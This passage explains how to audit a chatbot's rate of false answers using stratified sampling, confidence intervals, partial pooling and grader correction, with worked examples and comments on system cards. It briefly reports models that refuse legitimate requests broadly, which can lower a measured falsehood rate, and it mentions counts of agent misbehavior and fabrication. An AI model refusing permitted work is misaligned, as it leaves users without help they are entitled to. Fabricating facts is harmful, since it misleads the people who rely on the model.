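The researchers tested the method on an artificial population of 100,000 items in five strata, with error rates from 2% to 35%. The largest stratum had half the items and the lowest error rate, and the smallest had 1% of the items and the highest, much like the invented chatbot. With budgets of 100 to 2,000 answers, TS-Neyman's mean squared error was at most about 14% higher than that of the ideal allocation, which uses the true variances. Equal allocation's mean squared error was 36% to 49% higher than the ideal. A two-stage method that used the pilot's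 variances without correction had 4 to 38 times the ideal mean squared error, because a small pilot sample from a stratum often contains no errors.

TS-Neyman was also tested on a real classifier's mistakes in labeling online comments, with strata based on the classifier's confidence. It stayed within about 8% of the ideal. With a budget of 2,000 comments, it took 695 from the fifth where the classifier was least confident, compared with 703 for the ideal allocation. A rule that always followed the current best estimate took 1,506.

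The method is awkward for audits that rely on experts because it needs the result of one check before it can choose the next answer, and a hospital or law firm would probably want to review answers in batches. Morikawa and colleagues acknowledge that batches and delayed results can affect the early allocation. They also warn that optimizing a single average can leave little budget for small groups that matter for safety, and they advise combining the method with a minimum allocation for each stratum.

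### Using automated scores to guide human checks

An inexpensive model can also show where human checks are most useful. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a small model answer each question ten times and measured how much its answers differed in meaning. They sorted the questions into five strata by this measure and approximated each stratum's standard deviation from the small model's average agreement with itself. This let them approximate Neyman allocation for a larger model without a pilot.

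The paper compares the allocation rules on 3,000 questions from 57 academic subjects, with budgets of 50 to 800 labels. The table gives the average mean squared error as a percentage of the error from a plain random sample, which the paper calls uniform sampling. The last column gives the corresponding figures for the invented chatbot.

| Allocation | Academic questions | Invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
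| Equal | 90.9% | 140% |
| Proportional | 91.4% | 97% |
| Power (square root of size) | 86.3% | 84% |
| Neyman, approximated with the small model | 83.7% | Not applicable |
| Neyman, true standard deviations | 82.8% | 81% |

Equal allocation does much worse for the invented chatbot because one stratum has 70% of the traffic. Choi and colleagues found the same effect with GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, which they stratified by the model's stated confidence. Most answers fell into one or two strata. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points for equal allocation, 2.46 for proportional and 2.41 for Neyman with the true standard deviations. For a plain random sample of 200, it would be about 2.8 points.

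The approximation with the small model comes close to the best possible result, but the gain is modest. A squared error of 83.7% means the typical error is about 8% smaller.

The benefit of reviewing a larger share of answers in some strata depends on how much the strata differ. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, considers audits in which an automated grader rates every answer and people review some of them. Kim compares reviewing the same share of answers in two strata with reviewing a larger share where the grader predicts human ratings poorly. If the grader explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other, varying the share reduces the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%. If it explains 60% and 30%, the reduction is barely more than 2%, or about 40 reviews out of 2,000.

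Automated scores can also make an audit worse. Liu, Zou and colleagues ran simulations using 19 question-answering systems. Each system had answered 1,000 questions, and people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. The researchers divided each system's answers into ten strata by an automated score and used the scores to predict where human judgments would vary. Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase across all 19.

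The largest increase came from a stratum where the automated scores implied that nearly all the answers had adequate evidence, so the rule cut the stratum's sample from 25 answers to five. People had found adequate evidence for only 77% of the stratum's answers. Similarly, if the grader in a falsehood audit is confidently wrong about legal answers, the auditor could end up checking the fewest answers where the grader makes the most mistakes.

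Making the grader's predicted probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests, mostly because it moved the allocation closer to proportional. Making them more extreme increased the error in 26 of the 27.

Estimating most models' rates more precisely also does not guarantee picking the best model more often. With 250 labels per system, the score-guided allocation identified the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of simulated audits, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. The researchers recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata. For a falsehood audit, that could mean setting each domain's sample size first, including any minimum for law, and using the grader's scores only to spread the checks within the domain.

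## Computing the rates and their uncertainty

Fact-checking gives the auditor a count of false answers in each domain. Suppose the auditor of the invented chatbot checks 400 answers per domain and finds that the share of false answers in each domain exactly equals the true rate.

| Domain | Weight | False answers among 400 | Stratum rate | Share of the aggregate rate's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
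| Casual chat | 70% | 4 | 1% | 79% |
| Current events | 15% | 16 | 4% | 14% |
| Finance | 8% | 12 | 3% | 3% |
| Medicine | 5% | 32 | 8% | 3% |
| Law | 2% | 60 | 15% | 1% |

The aggregate rate, Σ W_h R_h, is again 2.24%. Its variance is the quantity that Neyman allocation minimizes:

Σ W_h² R_h(1 − R_h) / n_h

The sample rates give a variance of 0.153 squared percentage points, so the standard error is 0.39 points. An estimate that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95% of the time. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 3.0%.

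The formula assumes the checked answers are a small part of each stratum. If a stratum contains 500 answers and the auditor checks 400, the auditor should multiply that stratum's term by 1 − 400/500, which cuts the stratum's standard error by more than half. The smaller standard error applies only to the rate among those 500 answers, not to the rate among answers the model will give next month.

The formula also assumes that the sample sizes do not depend on the results. In one set of simulations, Liu, Zou and colleagues used a pilot to help set the sample sizes, then pooled its labels with the later ones. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

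### Pooling without weights

Without the weights, the 124 false answers among 2,000 give a rate of 6.2%, the same misleading figure as in the earlier example with 100 answers per domain. The usual interval around it runs from 5.1% to 7.3%. Checking ten times as many answers would narrow the interval to between 5.9% and 6.5%, but it would not correct the error caused by leaving out the weights.

Another way to apply the weights is to count each checked answer as the number of answers it represents. If the chatbot gives a million answers a month, each checked law answer represents 50 answers and each checked casual chat answer 1,750. Counting the false answers this way gives 7,000 in casual chat, 6,000 in current events, 2,400 in finance, 4,000 in medicine and 3,000 in law. The total is 22,400, or 2.24% of the million.

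The uncertainty calculation also has to match the sampling method. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, warn that formulas for a plain random sample can produce biased estimates or invalid intervals when the sample is stratified. If the auditor weights the rates correctly but calculates the standard error as if the 2,000 answers were a plain random sample, the result is 0.33 points instead of 0.39. The supposed 95% interval then contains the true rate only about 90% of the time.

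### Small and error-free samples

A proportional sample of 2,000 answers includes only 40 from law. If six of them are false, the estimated rate is 15%, and the normal approximation gives an interval of 3.9% to 26.1%. The Wilson interval is a better choice and runs from 7.1% to 29.1%.

The two methods differ in how they calculate the standard error. The normal approximation uses the observed rate of 15% throughout. The Wilson method considers every possible true rate and keeps those for which the observed 15% would be within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from the possible rate. If the true rate were 29.1%, for example, the standard error would be 7.2 points, and 15% would be right at the edge of the plausible results. With R for the observed rate, n for the sample size and z = 1.96, the limits are

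[R + z²/2n ± z √(R(1 − R)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The difference matters most when the auditor finds no false answers. If all 40 answers about law are true, the normal approximation gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the model could still make mistakes in law. The table also includes the exact interval, which is based on the binomial distribution and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

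| Method | 6 of 40 answers false | 0 of 40 answers false |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 3.9% to 26.1% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 7.1% to 29.1% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Exact | 5.7% to 29.8% | 0% to 8.8% |

When none of the 40 sampled answers is false, the auditor needs only an upper limit on the rate. If the underlying rate of false answers is R, the chance that all 40 are true is (1 − R)^40. This falls to 5% when R is 7.2%, so 7.2% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size, which gives 7.5%.

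The same calculation gives the number of error-free answers an auditor needs to show that a rate is below 1%. That number is 299, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 5%. Allowing one false answer raises the required sample to 473.

The normal approximation fails for falsehoods because they are rare. The number of false answers can't go below zero, so its distribution is lopsided when only a few are expected. A sample that happens to contain too few false answers also makes the estimated standard error too small, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is too low. For a domain with a true rate of 3%, such as finance, a sample of 40 has a 30% chance of containing no false answers, so the normal interval contains the true rate only about 70% of the time, compared with 97% for the Wilson interval.

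Normal intervals perform less badly when tested across a wide range of rates. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations in which the true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that, with samples of 20, normal intervals contained the true value 85.1% of the time on average and Wilson intervals 95.3%, but that the percentage for normal intervals fell close to zero at extreme rates.

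Falsehood rates tend to be near zero, so a few hundred answers may not be enough. For casual chat, with a true rate of 1%, the 95% normal interval from 400 answers contains the true rate only about 91% of the time. The interval's accuracy depends on the expected number of false answers, which is only four here.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) also notes that statisticians often recommend the Wilson interval, but not the normal approximation, for general use. The exact interval is reasonable for an auditor who prefers an interval that is slightly too wide to one that is sometimes too narrow.

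All of these methods assume the answers are independent. If the 40 law answers come in pairs from 20 conversations, and the outcomes within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 27 independent answers. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for such clusters also gives unreliable intervals in small samples.

### An interval for the aggregate rate

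A large total sample does not fully protect the aggregate rate from these problems. In the audit with 400 answers per domain, casual chat accounts for 79% of the variance, and its rate is based on only four false answers. One more false answer in casual chat would raise the aggregate rate by 0.175 percentage points, as much as 35 more would in law.

There is a 9% chance that at most one of the 400 casual answers is false. In that case, if the other domains have the counts in the first table, the upper end of the normal interval for the aggregate rate is at most 2.21%, below the true rate of 2.24%.

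The auditor can instead build the interval from the Wilson limits of the strata. If U_h is the upper limit for stratum h, the upper limit for the aggregate rate R is

R + √(Σ W_h² (U_h − R_h)²)

The lower limit is calculated the same way, but using the lower Wilson limits and subtracting instead of adding. For the counts in the first table, the interval is 1.7% to 3.4%, compared with 1.5% to 3.0% from the normal approximation. If the auditor finds no false answers in casual chat, the upper limit is just over 2.3%, so the interval still contains the true rate.

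### Several strata at once

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate. With five strata and an independent interval for each, the chance that all five intervals contain their true rates is 0.95^5, or 77%. With 15 strata, it is 46%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the strata. With five strata, each interval has a 1% chance of being wrong, making it a 99% interval. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5%, even if the errors are related. For six false answers in 40, the Wilson interval widens from 7.1%–29.1% to 5.6%–34.3%. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes 459 error-free answers instead of 299.

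Whether the correction is necessary depends on the claim. An auditor might list the domains shown to have rates below 1%. If all five true rates are exactly 1%, the chance of wrongly listing at least one domain is up to 23% without the correction. But if the auditor claims only that all five rates are below 1%, 299 error-free answers per domain are enough. That claim can be wrong only if a domain with a rate of 1% or more passes its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

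Picking out the worst domain after seeing the results creates a similar problem. Suppose 15 strata all have a true rate of 5%, and the auditor checks 40 answers in each. The probability that at least one stratum has an observed rate of 12.5% or more is 52%, even though any differences between the strata are due to chance.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling reduces such chance differences by moving each stratum's estimate toward a value predicted from all the strata, usually their average. Estimates from small samples move the most. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a standard formula from survey statistics:

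pooled estimate = γ_h × (stratum's own rate) + (1 − γ_h) × (predicted rate)

γ_h = σ² / (σ² + d_h)

Here d_h is the variance of the stratum's own estimate, and σ² is how much the true rates vary around the predicted ones. If the stratum has a large sample, d_h is small and the estimate stays close to the stratum's own rate. If the strata are nearly alike, σ² is small and the estimate moves close to the prediction.

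For the invented chatbot, the five domain rates average 6.2%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The law estimate, based on six false answers in 40, has a variance of about 32 squared percentage points. The weight on the law rate, γ, is therefore 25 / (25 + 32) = 0.44, and the pooled estimate is 0.44 × 15% + 0.56 × 6.2% = 10.1%. With 60 false answers in 400, the pooled estimate would be 14.0%.

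The true rate in law is 15%, so partial pooling has made the estimate worse. Over many audits with 40 law answers, the pooled estimates would average about 10%. Pooling would barely reduce the typical error, from 5.6 to 5.5 points, and nearly every estimate would now be below 15%, making the model look safer than it is. Pooling would help much more in medicine, where the true rate of 8% is close to the average. With 40 answers, the typical error there would fall from 4.3 to 2.6 points.

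Partial pooling can improve the estimates on average while hiding the domain that an audit most needs to find. A rare domain usually has a small sample, so its estimate is pulled more strongly toward the average, and the estimate shifts further if the domain's rate is unusually high. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review of statistical methods, lists borrowing information "without erasing rare groups" among the field's open problems.

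*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of small language models on many topics, using a version of partial pooling that predicts each topic's accuracy from features such as the model's confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this method reduced mean squared error by about 30% on average compared with using each topic's own results alone, and its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower.

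However, those intervals are designed to contain the true rate 95% of the time only on average across topics. Intervals that contain it 99% of the time in four domains and 79% in law meet that standard. Fogliato and colleagues warn that people who misunderstand this could draw unsupported conclusions, and that minimizing average error is the wrong goal for someone interested in only some of the groups. Their datasets also had at least 40 groups, whereas an auditor with five domains would have to estimate σ² from five numbers.

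A good prediction for each stratum helps more than pooling itself. Kawano and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 answers each. Moving the estimates toward a common average barely improved them. The typical error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points when the researchers also used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and let the estimates for related tasks influence each other more.

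For a falsehood audit, the prediction could come from an earlier audit or an automated grader. If it were high for law, the estimate for law would move toward a high rate instead of toward the average. For a consequential domain, it is still safer to publish the stratum's own rate and interval, with any pooled estimate next to them. Partial pooling is more useful for exploring many small subdivisions, where it is impractical to do enough checks for each.

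### Correcting an automated grader in each stratum

An automated grader can judge every answer in a stratum, but its mistakes bias the rate. Prediction-powered inference uses a sample of human checks to estimate and remove that bias. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, do this separately in each stratum. For a falsehood rate, their estimate is

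R_h = λ_h G_h + (1/n_h) Σ (y_i − λ_h g_i)

G_h is the share of answers that the grader marks as false in a large sample from the stratum. The sum covers the n_h answers that people have also checked. For each of these, y_i is 1 if the human checker finds a falsehood and 0 otherwise, and g_i is the grader's verdict, coded the same way. The aggregate rate is Σ W_h R_h, as before.

With λ_h = 1, the corrected rate is the grader's rate plus the average difference between the human and automated verdicts. If the grader marks 5% of all law answers as false, and the human falsehood rate is 10 percentage points higher than the grader's on the answers both have checked, the corrected rate is 15%. With λ_h = 0, the estimate uses only the human checks. The value of λ_h that gives the most precise estimate is approximately the covariance of the two verdicts divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts,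 so a grader that predicts human judgments poorly has little influence on the estimate.

A single correction for all domains is misleading if the grader is worse in law than in casual chat. In the table below, the grader misses two-thirds of the falsehoods in law, while its mistakes in casual chat cancel out. Across all traffic, the true rate is 0.53 percentage points higher than the grader's rate. The last column adds this average gap to the grader's rate in each domain.

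| Domain | True rate | Grader's rate | Gap in points | Rate after a single correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 1% | 1% | 0 | 1.53% |
| Current events | 4% | 3% | 1 | 3.53% |
| Finance | 3% | 2% | 1 | 2.53% |
| Medicine | 8% | 6% | 2 | 6.53% |
| Law | 15% | 5% | 10 | 5.53% |
| All answers | 2.24% | 1.71% | 0.53 | 2.24% |

The single correction gets the aggregate rate right, but it makes law look safer than medicine and overstates the rate in casual chat by half. The aggregate rate is right only if the human checks are representative of the traffic. If the auditor checks equal numbers from each domain and omits the weights, the average gap is 2.8 points and the aggregate rate comes out at 4.5%, twice the true figure.

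Separate corrections can also make the aggregate rate more precise. Fisch and colleagues simulated two strata in which the grader had different biases. A single correction was barely better than using the human labels alone, while separate corrections helped substantially. They also tested their method on a real dataset of summaries, which they stratified by the grader's scores. Using the method with 300 human ratings gave about the same precision as using 600 human ratings without a grader.

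*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives the exact variance of a similar estimate with λ_h = 1 and shows that stratifying helps most when the grader's average error differs between strata. The best strata for this purpose contain answers on which the grader makes similar mistakes, even if their falsehood rates differ.

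The grader reduces the standard error least where it is least accurate. If it never marks a true law answer as false, the correction lowers the standard error of the law rate from 1.8 to 1.5 percentage points with 400 human checks, and from 5.6 to 4.7 with 40. If the grader catches 80% of the falsehoods in casual chat and marks as many true answers false as it misses falsehoods, the standard error there falls from 0.50 to 0.30 points. Automated grading can therefore save many human checks in casual chat but few in law.

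The estimate of the grader's bias is itself uncertain. glide's *Stratified data*, a guide to a software library for such estimates, simulates a chatbot with users in three regions and a true hallucination rate of 8.4%. The grader alone gives an estimate of 3.9%, with an interval of 3.3% to 4.5%. The 400 human labels alone give 7.0% (4.5% to 9.5%), and adding the grader's verdicts narrows the interval to 5.0% to 9.0% without changing the estimate. The simulation sets the grader's bias in North America at 3 percentage points, but the estimate from the 100 human labels there is only 1 point.

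Fisch and colleagues guarantee the accuracy of their intervals only for large samples. If the human checkers and the grader find no falsehoods among the 40 checked answers in a stratum, the correction and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the normal approximation has the same problem as before. The correction also improves accuracy only slightly if the strata already reflect the grader's scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues sorted answers into ten score groups and found that the best fixed correction lowered the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3% in their main tests.

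### A Korean finance chatbot

The error rate in a stratum cannot be estimated if nobody checks any answers from it. In *K-FinHallu*, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a field test of a Korean financial chatbot that looks up documents before answering. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as errors, which included hallucinations, outdated source documents and answers that needed trimming. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers in detail and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations.

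The paper extrapolates from this to a hallucination rate of about 21.9%. The calculation is a stratified estimate with two strata:

(960 / 2,265) × 51.6% + (1,305 / 2,265) × 0% = 21.9%

The second term treats all 1,305 unflagged answers as free of hallucinations. The assessors had looked at those answers, so the rate among them is probably much lower than among the flagged ones. But a convincing fabrication is easy to miss, and the experts inspected only flagged answers. If 5% of the unflagged answers contained hallucinations, the count would rise by about 65 answers and the overall rate would rise to 24.8%.

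A confidence interval would not reveal this problem. If the 434 inspected answers were a random sample of the 960 flagged answers, the 95% interval for the overall rate would be 20.4% to 23.4%, which excludes 24.8%. The interval covers only the uncertainty from inspecting some of the flagged answers, because the rate of zero for unflagged answers is treated as certain in the calculation.

The paper also doesn't explain how the 434 answers were chosen. If the experts started with the most suspicious answers, the 51.6% is too high for the other 526. If we assume nothing about those 526, and still count no hallucinations among the unflagged answers, the overall rate could be from 9.9% to 33.1%.

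Kawano and colleagues show that selection can distort an estimate even when people check every kind of answer. They sampled from a dataset of users' satisfaction ratings, drawing responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of others. Treating this as a random sample biased the estimated satisfaction, and larger samples did not remove the bias. An auditor who knows the selection probabilities can correct for them with weights, but auditors usually don't know how likely a complaint or a reviewer's suspicion is to lead to a check.

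The solution for the Korean chatbot is to inspect a random sample of its unflagged answers. If 100 of them contained no hallucinations, the one-sided 95% upper limit for that stratum would be 3.0%, so unflagged answers could add at most 1.7 percentage points to the overall rate. If 300 contained none, they could add at most about 0.6 points.

Cho and colleagues also count irrelevant answers and unjustified refusals as hallucinations, so even a corrected figure would not be a falsehood rate. Only 45 of the 224 confirmed cases, or 4.4% of all answers, contradicted the source documents or the earlier conversation. Another 82 contained unsupported claims or opinions, and 65 answered questions for which the documents held too little evidence. Some of the statements in these last two groups may have been true. Counting all three groups as falsehoods would give 18.8%, so the definition of an error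 affects the estimate more than a 5% hallucination rate among the unflagged answers would.

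## Reporting the results and setting a pass rule

Readers can question the Korean chatbot's 21.9% only because Cho and colleagues published the counts behind it. Auditors measuring falsehoods should publish such counts for every stratum. These counts matter most when the results determine whether a model passes, because the same results can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### What to report for each stratum

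The table shows an audit that checked 800 of the invented chatbot's answers in casual chat and 300 in each of the other domains. The results happen to match the true rates, and the intervals come from the Wilson method.

| Stratum | Weight | Answers checked | False answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 70% | 800 | 8 | 1% | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| Current events | 15% | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.9% |
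| Finance | 8% | 300 | 9 | 3% | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| Medicine | 5% | 300 | 24 | 8% | 5.4% to 11.6% |
| Law | 2% | 300 | 45 | 15% | 11.4% to 19.5% |
| All answers | 100% | 2,000 | 98 | 2.24% | 1.8% to 3.1% |

Readers who have the counts can calculate their own intervals, merge strata or apply other weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one test of coding agents, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, received 42 flags for serious misbehavior in 50,319 tasks. Readers can use these counts to calculate a 95% interval of 0.06% to 0.11%, which they couldn't do from the percentage alone.

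The report should also explain what each interval covers. For some of its capability tests of GPT-5.2, OpenAI calculated intervals by resampling the model's repeated attempts at the same problems. The company warns that these intervals can be too narrow because they don't fully reflect how much the problems vary. An auditor who asked a chatbot the same 300 legal questions five times would have 1,500 answers but only 300 questions. An interval based on the repeated answers would apply to those 300 questions, not to legal questions in general.

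Each stratum needs a written definition, including the rule for mixed queries and the classifier's accuracy. The definition of a false answer matters just as much, because changing one word can change the reported rate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (the safety document that accompanies a new model) reports the share of answers with at least one major factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports the share with at least one factual error of any kind. The second definition would give a higher rate for the same answers if any of them contained only minor errors.

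Another item to report is the share of use that the audit leaves out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break content rules, based on a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI sampled only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it excluded conversations with images or other media. The card lists these exclusions, but its text doesn't give the share of ChatGPT's use they cover. That share could determine whether a model passes. If an audit of the invented chatbot left out a tenth of the traffic and found a rate of 2.24% in the rest, a rate above 9.8% in the missing tenth would push the overall rate past 3%.

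Finally, the report should show how long the answers are and how often the model declines to answer. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's. If an answer makes 11 claims instead of 20, each still with a 1% chance of being false, its chance of containing a falsehood falls from 18% to 10%. Users may prefer the shorter answers, but the model's knowledge hasn't improved. Refusals can also lower the falsehood rate. OpenAI notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores on resisting misuse may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A model that declined half of all legal questions could halve its falsehood rate in law without becoming more accurate on the questions it answers.

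### GPT-5.2: under 1% in five domains

With web browsing enabled, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of the five domains, including law, finance and current events, that OpenAI selected from its representative prompts. These separate rates are more informative than an overall rate, which could be low even if a tenth of the claims in a domain such as law were false. If the grader is accurate, the separate rates rule that out for these five domains.

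The 1% is probably a share of claims rather than answers, though the card's text doesn't make this clear. Aigazine, an AI news site, gives the card's overall figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers with a major error. If the 1% were a share of answers, answers in five fact-heavy domains would contain major errors less than a fifth as often as answers overall, which would be surprising unless browsing explains the difference. If it is a share of claims and errors are independent, a legal answer with 20 claims could have up to an 18% chance of containing a falsehood.

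The text also doesn't give the number of prompts in each domain or any confidence intervals. If the legal subset had 100 answers and the grader found no errors, the true share of false answers could still be as high as 3%. Without each domain's share of traffic, readers can't calculate how much it contributes to the total, or the rate outside the five domains.

Medicine is not among the domains. OpenAI tested health separately with HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written for each of its 5,000 conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 63% on the full benchmark, 42% on a harder version and 95% on a version called HealthBench Consensus. These scores can't be converted into falsehood rates, because an answer can lose points for leaving out advice, as in the medical and financial tests described earlier, and an answer with a false statement can still earn most of its points. Readers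 can therefore use the card to compare falsehood rates in law and finance, but not in medicine.

### GPT-5.6: three sets of difficult prompts

For the August update, OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of prompts:

- **Factuality Heavy**, the main set, represents ChatGPT conversations that call for many facts.
- **User Flagged Failures** contains conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error.
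- **High Stakes** contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

OpenAI states that the results "do not reflect production prevalence", which is how often errors occur in ordinary use. The sets are meant to give researchers a sensitive measure of progress. Hard prompts help because an improvement is much easier to detect when a model is wrong on 20% of prompts than when it is wrong on 1%.

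The card's text reports the results as relative changes. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the high-stakes prompts but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets. A reader can infer that both models are more accurate than their predecessor on difficult factual questions, and that Luna's improvement depends on the kind of question, which an average over the three sets would have hidden.

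The High Stakes set combines medicine, law and finance, so a large fall in errors across the whole set could hide a rise in legal errors. Nothing suggests that this happened with GPT-5.6, but the combined result can't rule it out.

The right divisor for converting falsehood rates on hard prompts into rates for ordinary use would probably differ between domains. OpenAI makes this kind of conversion in a test of whether GPT-5.2 treats users differently depending on whether their names sound male or female. The company chose prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic and divides the measured rate by ten. The invented chatbot described earlier had a falsehood rate of 55% on complicated legal questions and 15% on all legal questions, so the right divisor for law would be less than four. Dividing by ten would give 5.5%, a little over a third of the actual rate.

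A new model can do worse than its predecessor on a hard test without doing measurably worse in ordinary use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in simulated conversations designed to be difficult. When the company tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses on that subject. It plans to investigate the difference. Either result could be misleading, because bad responses on a rare subject are hard to detect in ordinary traffic.

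### GPT-6 Astra: only conversations that users flagged

The hallucination section of the September card for GPT-6 Astra covers only conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error in these conversations and how often it repeats the error the user reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI expects the error rates in this test to be much higher than in ordinary use and warns against reading them as production rates.

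The July card for GPT-5.6 used the same kind of test, as did two October cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Both October cards list only flagged conversations under hallucinations.

Flagged conversations are good for checking whether known mistakes have gone away, but they are weak evidence of which domains are worst, because users can report only the errors they notice. Suppose users of the invented chatbot flag 10% of the false answers in casual chat and current events, but only 2% in finance, medicine and law, where mistakes are harder for laypeople to spot. Medicine and law account for 31% of all false answers but would make up only 9% of the flagged ones.

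The selection can also favor the newer model. Suppose an old and a new model each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 20 of those questions are missed by both. If users of the old model flag all 100 of its failures, and each model repeats its mistakes when tested again, the old model gets every flagged question wrong and the new one gets 20% wrong. The new model seems to make 80% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate on the full 1,000 questions. The effect is weaker if the flags come from models older than the old model being compared. The August results suggest that selection explains at most part of OpenAI's reported progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol also improved by roughly 60% on the Factuality Heavy prompts, which are not described as being based on users' complaints.

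OpenAI has a method that could supply rates for ordinary use. In the July card, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and used an automated grader to look for violations. This produced forecasts such as 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 answers. To check the method, the company simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's real traffic. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Misaligned behavior included fabricating facts. OpenAI describes this as very rare but cautions that the grader for this category is less precise than others.

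A falsehood audit could use the same replayed conversations, with a classifier sorting them by domain and a fact-checking grader judging the answers. Because the conversations are a random sample, the audit would need 15,000 of them to get 300 answers in a domain with 2% of the traffic. That is a small number for OpenAI, which in the Astra card simulated more than 50,000 coding tasks, each taking far more computing than a legal question.

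### Four rules with a 3% limit

Any pass rule has to specify what it counts. By Aigazine's figures, GPT-5.2 Thinking would meet a 3% limit on false claims (0.8%) but exceed a 3% limit on answers with a major error (5.8%). The following rules all apply to answers rather than individual claims.

A developer could apply a 3% limit to the invented chatbot's aggregate rate or to each domain's rate. The limit could also depend on the risk level, with 3% for each high-risk domain (finance, medicine and law) and 5% for each of the others. A fourth option is to limit errors weighted by harm. With the earlier harm weights (1, 2, 5, 20 and 10), the chatbot has 1,410 harm points per 10,000 answers. It would have 780 if every domain had a falsehood rate of exactly 3%, so a 3% limit corresponds to 780 points, and the chatbot's harm-weighted rate is 5.4%.

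The last column of the table shows the results after an update that cuts the rates in medicine and finance to 1% and changes nothing else.

| Rule | Original chatbot | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate rate at most 3% | Passes (2.24%) | Passes (1.73%) |
| Every domain at most 3% | Fails in current events, medicine and law | Fails in current events and law |
| High-risk domains at most 3%, others at most 5% | Fails in medicine and law | Fails in law |
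| Harm-weighted rate at most 3% | Fails (5.4%) | Passes (2.4%) |

The aggregate rule barely protects people with legal questions. With the other domains unchanged, the original chatbot's falsehood rate in law could rise from 15% to 53% before the aggregate rate reached 3%. Any stratum's rate can rise until the aggregate reaches the limit, and each percentage point of increase in a stratum with a weight of 2% adds only 0.02 percentage points to the aggregate.

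A harm-weighted limit fails the original chatbot, mainly because of medicine, but passes the updated one despite its problem in law. Law has a harm weight of 10 but so little traffic that it still makes up only 8% of the combined weight, compared with 38% for medicine. Once medicine improves, a model can meet the limit even if one in seven of its legal answers is false. Harm weights make a rare domain count for more, but under any rule based on a total, good results in one domain can offset bad results in another.

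Only the rules with a separate limit for law fail the updated chatbot. The rule that applies 3% everywhere also fails it over current events, where the rate is 4% and many mistakes would be harmless, such as a wrong football score. Limits by risk level avoid this and are strictest in the domains where mistakes do the most damage. But they have to apply to each high-risk domain separately. After the update, finance, medicine and law together have a rate of 2.9%, so a 3% limit on all high-risk answers combined would also pass the chatbot.

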